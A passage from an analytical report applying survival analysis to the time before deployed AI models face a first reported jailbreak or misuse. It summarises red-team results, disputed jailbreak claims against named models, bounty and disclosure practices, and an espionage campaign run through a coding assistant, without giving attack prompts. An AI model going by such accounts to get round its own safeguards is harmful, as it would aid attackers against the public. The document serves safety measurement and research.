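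The bound therefore depends on how much FAR.AI tested. Grok 4.5 on biological requests has the same bound as Claude Fable 5 on all requests, and a test with twice as many candidates and no successes would roughly double it. The true cost of finding a universal jailbreak of this type for Claude Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million, or none may exist.

Timm and colleagues also overstate what the bound shows when they say, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. The bound is on the *average* cost. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, about 63% of attackers would find one within the first 333 tries and spend less than the average.

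The automated scoring probably makes the models look more secure than they are. Checked against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful responses and counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. If these rates applied to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. For biological requests, the scoring missed a third of successes, so at that rate even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the biological results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak evidence of strong safeguards.

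The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner would probably pay more. But the test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so a skilled attacker might succeed where the test's attacks failed.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to jailbreak a system when they can adapt their attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had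 tested, so none of its times were censored.

The roughly 40-fold increase is encouraging, but it comes from one search per system. If both systems were equally hard to break and the hazard of success was constant during each search, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5% of such comparisons. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the public weakness helps explain why the first search was so short. AISI also chose which two systems to compare, and it reports much more limited progress for some other systems and for requests outside biology.

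Jailbreak times can differ almost as much within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A tracker that counted any jailbreak would probably record an event for this model on its first day, while one that counted only biological jailbreaks might not record one until much later.

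Developers may now protect some other areas better too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The article doesn't make clear whether the jailbreak was universal, so this figure may not be comparable with the earlier 10 minutes and 7 hours. Six hours of specialist work is also very little time compared with the year that a model may be public.

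### Why attempts can't be turned into days

The missing information is the attack rate. Let N(t) be the number of attempts that attackers have made on a model by day t. If these attempts are like the ones in the test, the two survival curves are related by

S_days(t) = S_attempts(N(t))

For a popular model, N(t) could pass ten almost immediately after release, and Topol's curves contain no information beyond ten. Developers may be able to estimate N(t) from their logs, but outsiders usually can't.

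Attempts on a deployed model are also unlikely to resemble those in the test. Controlled tests divide attempts evenly among a fixed list of requests, whereas attackers can choose the easiest requests and copy methods that have worked for others. The formula also gives the time to a first success, which counts as a first report only if someone publishes it.

Differences in attacker spending can even change the order in which models fail. At FAR.AI's prices, a universal jailbreak costs 4.8 times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Grok 4.5. If attackers spent $10 a day on each model, the average wait for a jailbreak would be about 28 days for Gemini and 6 for Grok. If they spent $100 a day on Gemini because more people use it, and still only $10 on Grok, Gemini's average wait would fall to about 3 days, shorter than Grok's despite Gemini's stronger safeguards.

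## How long do deployed models last before a first report, and does heavier use shorten that time?

Well-known models often face a public jailbreak claim within a day or two of release. It is much less clear how long they last before someone finds a universal jailbreak or misuses them. Nobody appears to have measured whether heavier use shortens any of these times.

### One model, four results

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and was available only to a few trusted partners. Because anyone could use Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. When they block a request in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

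On 10 June, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots and claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that he had overcome the model's conversational refusals, which doesn't disable the classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information anyone could find. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

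Even if Opus 4.8 wrote some of those answers after a handover, a user of the Fable 5 service still received them, so they would count in a study whose unit is the service. The claim that the content was harmless is a more serious objection, but it comes from the company that makes the product.

Two days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as minor because every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

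Outside experts disagreed about whether the model had failed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, called the behaviour "the model working as intended" in a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduced. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, considered the restrictions bypassed.

No universal jailbreak had come to light by 30 June, according to Anthropic, and Timm and colleagues found none when they tested the model in the week of 13 July. Fable 5 therefore has at least four possible entries in a survival dataset:

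| What counts as the event | Evidence | Entry for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any public claim | Pliny's post of 10 June | event on day 1 |
| A bypass that the developer acknowledges | Amazon's finding, public on 12 June | event on day 3 |
| A universal jailbreak | none in FAR.AI's July test | censored on day 34 |
| Misuse | none in Anthropic's review during launch week | censored by about day 3 |

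The third entry makes Fable 5 look slightly more durable than it was. The model was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so the public could attack it on only about 15 of those 34 days. It returned with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, so FAR.AI tested somewhat stronger safeguards than the ones Anthropic had launched.

Anthropic changed the safeguards again in August, this time loosening them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. The July result for biology may not hold for the service after that change.

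### Would a severity scale settle it?

A graded scale might seem a better way to define the event than arguing over the word "jailbreak". In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is graded CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. Amazon's finding would probably get that grade if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same.

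The scale would distort a survival curve because it measures capability gain against the tools available when the assessor applies it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that finds a 2021 software flaw is severe in December 2021 but gets CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A study could grade each jailbreak as of its report date, but a model released after strong rivals would still get lower grades than the same model released before them.

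The other problem is that publication can raise a jailbreak's grade, because a jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability once it is public and zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. A curve of the time to the first jailbreak at CJS-2 or above would therefore partly measure publicity, which a severity threshold is meant to filter out.

### Eight dated releases

The table below covers eight releases up to a cut-off of 31 July 2026. Each model was included because somebody reported a jailbreak of it, so the table is an illustration rather than a representative sample. Two security firms, NeuralTrust and Adversa AI, made three of the jailbreak claims. Dataconomy (2025) reported Pliny's post about gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, covered the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

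| Model | Access | General release | First claim | Days | Source of the claim | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open weights | 20 Jan 2025 | by 31 Jan 2025 | at most 11 | Cisco's test | not established |
| Grok 4 | service | 9 Jul 2025 | 11 Jul 2025 | 2 | NeuralTrust | not established |
| gpt-oss | open weights | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 | Pliny's screenshots | not established |
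| GPT-5 | service | 7 Aug 2025 | 8 Aug 2025 | 1 | NeuralTrust | by 1 Dec 2025 |
| K2 Think | open weights | 9 Sep 2025 | by 11 Sep 2025 | at most 2 | Adversa AI | not established |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | service | Feb 2026 | by 29 Jul 2026 | under 180 | FAR.AI's test | by 29 Jul 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | service | 9 Jun 2026 | 10 Jun 2026 | 1 | Pliny's screenshots, disputed | none found by mid-July |
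| GPT-5.6 Sol | service | 9 Jul 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 0 | OpenAI's own system card | 9 Jul 2026 |

A date marked "by" is only an upper limit, because an earlier claim may exist. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is nearly useless, since the first claim could have come at any time in the about five months before FAR.AI published. The entry for GPT-5 relies on the AISI talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Its speaker mentioned working with OpenAI to find and fix attacks on that model, and said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

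These dates don't justify a survival curve, because the table includes only models with a claim. Four of the eight had one within a day, so the estimated median would be one day, and the curve would inevitably fall to zero by the last claim. To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose the releases before searching for reports, for example by taking every model above a certain size published in one month.

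There is no column for confirmed misuse because public accounts of misuse seldom identify the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the claim about every model

GPT-5.6 Sol's first reported jailbreak came before most people could use the model. OpenAI previewed it to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June and opened it to everyone on 9 July. In the system card, the safety document it published on launch day, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks during privileged testing, often within hours. According to *Policy Pulse*, some of them worked for long tasks that the model carried out by itself.

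The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were discovered before release but first publicly reported on day 0. If that report counts as an event, the Kaplan-Meier curve starts below 1. However, the jailbreaks may no longer have worked on the public version, because OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. A study of failures in the public service would need evidence that a jailbreak worked after launch, and under that rule GPT-5.6 Sol might have no event on day 0.

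FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few days later. The model did as well as Fable 5 in that test but has a very different entry in the table. GPT-5.5 also had conflicting results. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, but Timm and colleagues found none. The most likely reason for the difference is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's finding, which may have contributed. One team's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

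Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This broader search is better evidence than FAR.AI's test alone, although the account of it comes from the developer.

On 24 July 2026, somebody claimed that a single jailbreak technique worked on all major models but withheld it. Fable 5 was then 45 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol was 15. If a survival study counts claims as events, it would record a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on day 45. If it requires independent reproduction, it would record no event from this claim until an outsider obtained the technique and reproduced the result. Withholding the technique was probably the responsible choice, but it prevents researchers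 from verifying the event.

### How long after release does misuse appear?

Developers' threat reports are the best source of misuse dates, because developers can see the conversations. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before it published the report.

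The time since release is harder to work out, because Claude Code is a tool that can run on several models. Two possibilities give quite different answers:

| If the attackers used | Released | Days until detection | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | about 116 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | about 41 | 100 |

The misuse must have begun before Anthropic detected it, so the times to detection are upper limits on the time to first misuse. An analyst also can't record the event for both models unless both were used. The analyst could reasonably treat Claude Code as the unit instead, but its follow-up would start even earlier, and the result would be of little use for judging any particular model's safeguards.

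Other cases have even less detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are good evidence that misuse happens, but the paper gives no model or starting date for either, so they can't be used to calculate survival times.

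Barton-Cooper and Gleave also explain why some jailbreaks never become public. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. A model can therefore go a long time without a public report because its developer runs an active bounty programme. Anthropic has since opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing. As a result, Fable 5 may receive more public reports even if its safeguards stay the same.

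A developer that ignores reports can cause a similar delay. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that a model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, and he described this publicly on 3 August 2026. If that was the first public mention, the jailbreak entered the public record nine or ten months after it was discovered.

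### Do more users bring earlier attacks?

With the same safeguards, a model with more users should fail sooner because people should attack it more often. This assumes that popular and obscure models attract the same mix of people, which is unlikely when attackers can choose their model.

No published dataset appears to relate a model's users or downloads to the time until its first report, but there is evidence that a few testers attack prominent models as soon as they launch. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) explains that the security company 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model on release. Eleven of them worked on Fable 5 on the first day. Pliny posted the next day, and Amazon's finding had reached the government by the day after that. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the red-team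 study in which five AI judges graded the attempts, appeared on 16 June. Access had ended on 12 June, so unless its testers had special access, they must have run their attacks in the first few days.

When testers are this quick, the time to a first claim barely measures how strong the safeguards are. Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Suppose 0DIN tries its catalogue in random order over 24 hours. With k working jailbreaks, the first success comes on average after about 1/(k + 1) of the run, which is about 11 minutes for Opus 4.7 and two hours for Fable 5. A dataset that records dates in days would not show the effect of this twelvefold fall in the number of working jailbreaks.

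The counts deserve some caution because 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of test, Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and the suspension cut the work on Fable 5 short. Hall also blames the suspension on Pliny's post, but Anthropic, which dealt with the government directly, attributes it to Amazon's finding. The improvement is still large enough that it is probably real.

The Fable 5 case doesn't show whether testers came because of the model's users or its fame, since both its potential audience and its publicity were enormous from the start. On 12 June, three days after release, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Testers who attack on launch day can't be reacting to months of heavy use. If anything, they are responding to the use they expect. A study that compared average use over the first year with the time to a first report would therefore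 find that popular models fail sooner, even if use itself had no effect.

Capability is another possible explanation. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5's hacking skills make it especially attractive to criminals, and the most capable models also tend to get the most users and press. Money matters too. OpenAI launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge together with gpt-oss, which gave people a reason to attack it that had nothing to do with how many others were using it. (Pliny posted his result publicly instead of submitting it privately.)

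FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. If so, strong safeguards on a popular model may push attackers towards a less popular one with weak safeguards, whose first misuse could then come sooner. This would weaken or even reverse the link between heavier use and earlier first misuse. Such switching seems plausible for criminals, who want help from any model that will give it, but much less so for researchers who want to be first to break a famous model.

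New attacks appear on dates unrelated to a model's age or popularity. CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that in Anthropic's results from January 2026, 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. The following month, AISI developed a more powerful attack method. A model released in December would have faced it in its third month, and one released in February would have faced it at launch. A comparison of heavily and lightly used models must therefore use models released at about the same time.

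### What software security can add

The closest measured precedent comes from software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith studied the time from the release of popular programs and operating systems to their first disclosed vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon period. Its length depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system, and factors outside the software mattered more than its quality. Reusing code from earlier versions made vulnerabilities easier to find because attackers already knew that code.

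Attackers' familiarity with earlier models fits the jailbreak evidence well. A new chat model accepts the same ordinary language as the last one, so attackers can start with the techniques that worked before, and 0DIN's first-day results show that some still work. That would explain why jailbreak claims arrive after a day, whereas a new program often has a honeymoon period. Universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models may be closer to the software pattern, since attackers have to learn how new classifiers behave.

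The study is less helpful on the effect of use. Its programs were all popular, so it can't show how long an obscure program lasts. Familiarity also differs from the number of users, because a program can have millions of users but few people who know how to attack it.

Householder and colleagues studied a later stage, the release of exploit code, and found that only about 4% of catalogued vulnerabilities had public exploits within a year (*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, 2020). A vulnerability report may only describe a flaw, leaving someone to write the code that exploits it. But once the finder of a working jailbreak publishes its full text, anyone can try it until the developer blocks it. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many jailbreaks criminals could use. It is more relevant to findings like the July 2026 claim, where the public knows of a weakness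 but doesn't have the means to use it.

The figure is also per vulnerability, whereas a survival curve for deployed models is per model. If a program had 100 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 4.1% chance of a public exploit within a year, the chance of at least one exploit would be 1 − 0.959¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. Likewise, a model with many known jailbreaks could be almost certain to have at least one used for misuse, even if nearly all of them go unused.

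## When is censoring independent, and how does attacker interest break it?

The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the models still under observation to stand in for those that have left. Censoring is independent if this substitution is fair, meaning that models that leave at a given age have the same hazard afterwards as models of that age that stay. For every age s at which models leave and every later age t,

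h(t | left at s) = h(t | stayed at s)

Independence is hard to check because nobody is watching the models that left. In the 12-model dataset, the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives the model that left on day 20 a 25.9% chance of a report by day 75. Independence requires this figure to be right on average for models that leave on day 20, but not necessarily for each one. Models also don't have to leave at random. For example, losing a model because its developer went bankrupt doesn't break independence, provided that bankrupt developers' models are neither easier nor more tempting to attack than the rest.

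Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, proved that a slightly weaker condition is enough for the curve itself. As the dataset grows, the Kaplan-Meier estimate approaches the true survival function if and only if the hazard among observed subjects equals the hazard in the whole population at every age. Errors about subjects that leave at different times can therefore cancel. In one constructed example, a subject that leaves at time 0.4 is certain to have its event by time 0.6, compared with a one-in-three chance among all subjects without an event at 0.4. Subjects that leave earlier tend to have their events later than expected, so the errors cancel and the estimate still approaches the true curve.

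Such exact cancellation would be very unlikely in real data. The stronger condition also matters for forecasting what will happen to the models under observation. Suppose a company wants to know how likely a tracked model that has gone 60 days without a report is to go another 60. The ratio Ŝ(120)/Ŝ(60) estimates this probability correctly only if the tracked models are representative of all models that have lasted 60 days.

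### What "informative" can mean

"Informative censoring" usually means censoring that breaks independence, but in likelihood theory it means that the censoring rate carries information about the hazard. Suppose a researcher knows from private data that every model has a hazard of 1% a day, and drops models by lottery at exactly half that rate. Anyone who knew the rule could estimate the hazard from how often models are dropped, so the censoring is informative in the likelihood sense. But the lottery drops models regardless of their risk, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate is still valid, although it doesn't use the information in the censoring rate.

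*The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* uses "non-informative" differently, to mean that knowing when someone left the study gives no additional information about that person's future. This is close to what independence means here. Topol calls the censoring in the repeated-request test informative because resisting every attack is evidence of robustness. Every right-censored observation provides this kind of evidence, and it does not bias the curve.

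"Independent" is ambiguous too. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for a condition that holds within groups of subjects with the same known characteristics. Their example is a cancer study in which patients with high-grade tumours die sooner and also leave the study at a different rate. Censoring is then dependent across all patients, but it may be independent among patients with the same tumour grade. Because the term has so many meanings, a study of first reports should state which models left the study and why, instead of only calling the censoring independent.

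### How a deployed model leaves observation

*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) points out that classical texts usually state one assumption about censoring and don't distinguish between the events that cause it. For deployed models, these events differ enough that the assumption needs to be judged separately for each.

| Why observation ends | Independent if | Dependent if |
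|---|---|---|
| The study closes | hazard is unrelated to release date | attackers reach newer models sooner, or newer models have better safeguards |
| The developer retires or replaces the model | the schedule depends only on the model's age | the decision depends on use, or on a jailbreak that isn't public yet |
| The researcher stops searching for reports | a lottery or a fixed time limit decides | the researcher gives up on models that few people use or write about |

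For some developers' models, retirement has little effect on the first year of the survival curve. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each active model an earliest expected retirement date, one year after release. The earliest retirements on the list came about a year after release, but Claude Haiku 3 lasted more than two years. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. That reason isn't directly related to jailbreaks, but demand for a model probably affects which one the company retires next.

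OpenAI explicitly linked retirement to use when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they objected. A model can therefore be retired sooner if few people use it, or later if loyal users object.

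The exit date also depends on which service the study follows. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, 190 days after GPT-5's release, but left the API (the interface through which other software uses the models) unchanged. A study of ChatGPT would therefore stop observing GPT-5 on day 190, while a study of the API would continue. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and also remained available through the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Anthropic's models can similarly remain available from Amazon or Google, which set their own retirement dates.

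A withdrawal prompted by a secret jailbreak would break independence most clearly. Suppose a tester tells a developer about a universal jailbreak on day 80, and the developer withdraws the model on day 85, before anyone publishes. The estimator gives this model the same chance of a later report as models that stayed online, although a report would probably have come within weeks. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 raises a related problem, because Amazon's narrower finding led to the model's removal but would not count as an event in a study of universal jailbreaks.

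Once a developer retires a model that only it can run, the public can no longer jailbreak it, so retirement is a competing event. Treating retirement as censoring means estimating how long models would last before a first reported jailbreak or misuse if developers never retired them. Similarly, organ transplant candidates in Switzerland may die or leave the waiting list before they receive an organ. *Selection Bias in Reporting of Median Waiting Times in Organ Transplantation* found that treating these exits as censoring biased Kaplan-Meier estimates of the median waiting time by 5% to 12%, depending on the organ. Retirement is less of a problem for open-weight models, because people can keep using their copies.

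The least visible way for a model to leave the study is for the researcher to stop looking for reports about it. If the researcher searches for reports on every model for exactly one year, there is no reason to expect bias within that year. But we should expect bias if the researcher tends to drop models that never make the news, because those models probably have few users and few attackers.

### Popular and obscure models

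Attackers' preference for popular models doesn't bias the Kaplan-Meier curve by itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 models are popular and have a hazard of 0.02 a day, while the other 500 are obscure and have a hazard of 0.001. If every model stays under observation, true survival at day 100 is the average of the two groups:

S(100) = ½(e⁻²) + ½(e^−0.1) = ½(0.135 + 0.905) = 0.520

By day 50, about 184 popular and 476 obscure models have no report, so the popular share of the at-risk set has fallen from half to 28%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator handles this change correctly because the at-risk set has the same mix of models as the set without a report.

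Departures are also harmless if they occur at the same rate in both groups. If models in both groups leave observation at a rate of 0.02 a day, only 68 popular and 175 obscure models remain at risk on day 50, but popular models still make up 28% of the total. The curve becomes less precise, but it still tends towards 0.520 at day 100 as the number of models grows.

Bias appears when popularity affects both the hazard and the rate of leaving. *Exploring causality from observational data* describes the general problem: selection can distort a result when exposure and outcome are both associated with it. Here it distorts the mix of models at risk:

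| Which models leave at 0.02 a day | Popular at risk on day 50 | Obscure at risk on day 50 | Popular share | Observed hazard per day | Kaplan-Meier limit at day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 476 | 28% | 0.0063 | 0.520 |
| Both groups | 68 | 175 | 28% | 0.0063 | 0.520 |
| Popular only | 68 | 476 | 12% | 0.0034 | 0.652 |
| Obscure only | 184 | 175 | 51% | 0.0107 | 0.342 |

To derive the last column, let π(t) be the popular share of the at-risk set. The observed hazard is a weighted average of the two groups' hazards:

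0.02 × π(t) + 0.001 × (1 − π(t)) = 0.001 + 0.019 × π(t)

Suppose developers retire only popular models. These models then leave the at-risk set at a total rate of 0.04 a day, half through reports and half through retirement, while obscure models leave at 0.001. The popular share is

π(t) = e^(−0.04t) / (e^(−0.04t) + e^(−0.001t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.039t))

The integral of this share from day 0 to day 100 is 17.26. The cumulative hazard is therefore 0.001 × 100 + 0.019 × 17.26 = 0.428, which gives a survival estimate of e^−0.428 = 0.652. This estimate is too high because it increasingly uses obscure models to represent the popular ones that have left the sample.

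If the researcher loses track of only obscure models, obscure models leave the at-risk set at a rate of 0.021 a day and popular ones at 0.02. The popular share of the set is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.001t)), which stays close to one half, and the area under it over the first 100 days is 51.25. The cumulative hazard at day 100 is 0.1 + 0.019 × 51.25 = 1.074, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate tends to 0.342 as the sample grows. The estimator treats the lost models as if they faced the same average risk as those still tracked, about half of which are popular, but the lost models would probably have gone years without a report.

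Collecting more models would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. In every row of the table, censoring is independent within each group, because a popular model that leaves observation has the same later hazard as a popular model that stays. The error comes from pooling the groups without adjusting for popularity.

The rates are invented, and the retirement rate is unrealistically high. At 0.02 a day, a popular model would last 50 days on average, whereas Anthropic's models last at least about a year. Retirement hardly matters for a study that counts any jailbreak claim, because most flagship models have one long before they are retired. It could matter a lot for confirmed misuse or universal jailbreaks, which may take longer to appear. A small research team that stops checking obscure models within weeks seems much more plausible, so the downward bias may be more common.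 Both kinds of censoring could occur in the same study, and nobody has measured their net effect.

### Why the end of the study can cause bias

If hazard depends on release date, censoring at a fixed closing date makes the later part of the curve a poor guide to newer models, because only older models have been deployed long enough to contribute to it. This is true even though the closing date applies to every model, whether or not it has had a report.

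Suppose half the models came out 100 days before the closing date and half came out 50 days before. Attackers have become faster, so the hazard is 0.005 a day for the older models and 0.015 for the newer ones. If every model were followed for 100 days, average survival would be 0.415. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses both groups up to day 50, when survival is 0.626. After that it uses only the older models. Of those that reach day 50, 77.9% survive the next 50 days, so the estimate at day 100 is 0.626 × 0.779 = 0.487.

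If newer models had better safeguards, the estimate would be too low instead. With the two hazards swapped, average survival at day 100 is still 0.415, but only 47.2% of the older models that reach day 50 survive to day 100, so the estimate falls to 0.296. Overgaard and Hansen note that the Kaplan-Meier estimate isn't necessarily valid just because the end of follow-up can be defined without reference to the event.

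There is good evidence that attacks change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%.

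These figures measure a detector's mistakes, not how often attackers got help from a model, so they can't be converted into hazards. They also come from 2023, and Piet and colleagues simulated when some of the jailbreaks appeared, based on their popularity on a website. The result still matters for survival curves, because models released at different times face different attacks at the same age. But developers may have trained newer models to resist attacks that were already known.

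The net effect of release date is therefore uncertain. The fall from 130 working jailbreaks to 11 across three successive Anthropic models suggests that newer models are harder to attack, but the more powerful method that AISI developed in early 2026 suggests that attackers are improving too. A one-year survival estimate describes models at least a year old and the attacks they faced, so it may be a poor forecast for a model released this week.

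### Unnoticed misuse is a different problem

Obscure models can also stay in the dataset while their misuse goes unnoticed, which is called detection bias. Suppose the hazards of 0.02 and 0.001 in the two-group example are for misuse, not first reports. Suppose also that all misuse of popular models becomes public at once, but each case involving an obscure model has only a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The hazard of a first report for obscure models is then 0.0001 a day, and the Kaplan-Meier curve tends to 0.563 at day 100.

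Censoring is independent in this case because no model leaves observation early. The estimate exceeds the true survival of 0.520 only because most misuse of obscure models goes unreported. Lack of attention to obscure models can therefore bias the curve in either direction. The curve falls too low if the researcher stops watching these models and censors them at that point, but it overestimates survival without misuse if the researcher keeps counting them as watched when nobody would notice their misuse.

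Missed events can bias survival estimates. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (Carrigan, Whipple et al., 2019) compared the medical records of 10,195 lung cancer patients with a national death index. The records contained about 91% of the deaths, and the missing deaths raised estimated median survival by 0.6 to 0.9 months. In simulations where the records contained only 63% or 73% of the deaths, the error was 3.3 to 9.7 months.

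Detection bias and dependent censoring can also occur together. Of the patients whose deaths were missing from the records, 74% had their last recorded activity within four months of dying. Carrigan and colleagues had to treat that activity as the end of observation, so these patients left the study when their risk was highest. A tracker would have the same problem if a developer withdrew a model after misuse it never disclosed.

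### How can anyone tell whether censoring is independent?

Exit times and reasons for exit alone can't show whether censoring is independent, because Overgaard and Hansen proved that any such dataset is compatible with some population in which it is. In the two-group example, if popular models retire early, the data look the same as data from a population with a true survival of 0.652 and independent censoring. A good fit to the curve is therefore no evidence that censoring is independent.

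A researcher with data on popularity can partly check whether censoring is independent by drawing a reverse Kaplan-Meier curve for each group. This curve treats leaving as the event and a first report as censoring. If only popular models retire, the reverse curve on day 50 is at 0.37 for popular models and at 1 for obscure ones. Such a gap shows that popularity affects leaving, and the researcher then has to check whether it also affects the hazard. Similar curves would be reassuring but not conclusive, because an unrecorded characteristic, such as a model's skill at hacking, could still affect both leaving and the hazard.

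Meirson, Ofer and colleagues (2025), in *Reanalysis of Urothelial Cancer Chemoimmunotherapy Trials With Differential Censoring*, used this check on three trials that added immunotherapy to chemotherapy for advanced bladder and related cancers. In the two trials where patients knew which treatment they were getting, censoring in the analysis of cancer progression was much heavier in the chemotherapy-only groups. The gap peaked at 38 percentage points in one of these trials and 31 in the other, compared with 9 in the blinded trial.

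Meirson and colleagues suspect that healthier, better-informed patients left to look for other treatments, so those who stayed made chemotherapy alone look worse than it was. This resembles obscure, low-risk models dropping out of a tracker. One of the unblinded trials, CheckMate901, had also reported that immunotherapy reduced deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). Adjustment raised the ratio to 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17), even though the gap between the groups in censoring for survival never exceeded about 7 percentage points. The adjustment made the harsh assumption that the extra patients who left the chemotherapy group would have lived as long as its longest survivors, so 0.95 is better read as a stress test than as a corrected result.

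Transplants censor liver patients much as early retirement censors popular models, because doctors give priority to the patients most likely to die. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* (de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,274 patients on a European waiting list. Within 90 days of joining it, 65% of those with the highest severity scores had a transplant, compared with 12% of those with the lowest. Treating transplants as independent censoring therefore makes waiting look safer than it is. Correcting for this raised the estimated 90-day risk of death from 47.0% to 57.2% at a score of 29, but only from 10.3% to 12.2% at a score of 20. The correction barely changed how well the scores ranked patients, so scores can rank patients well even when the survival estimates are wrong.

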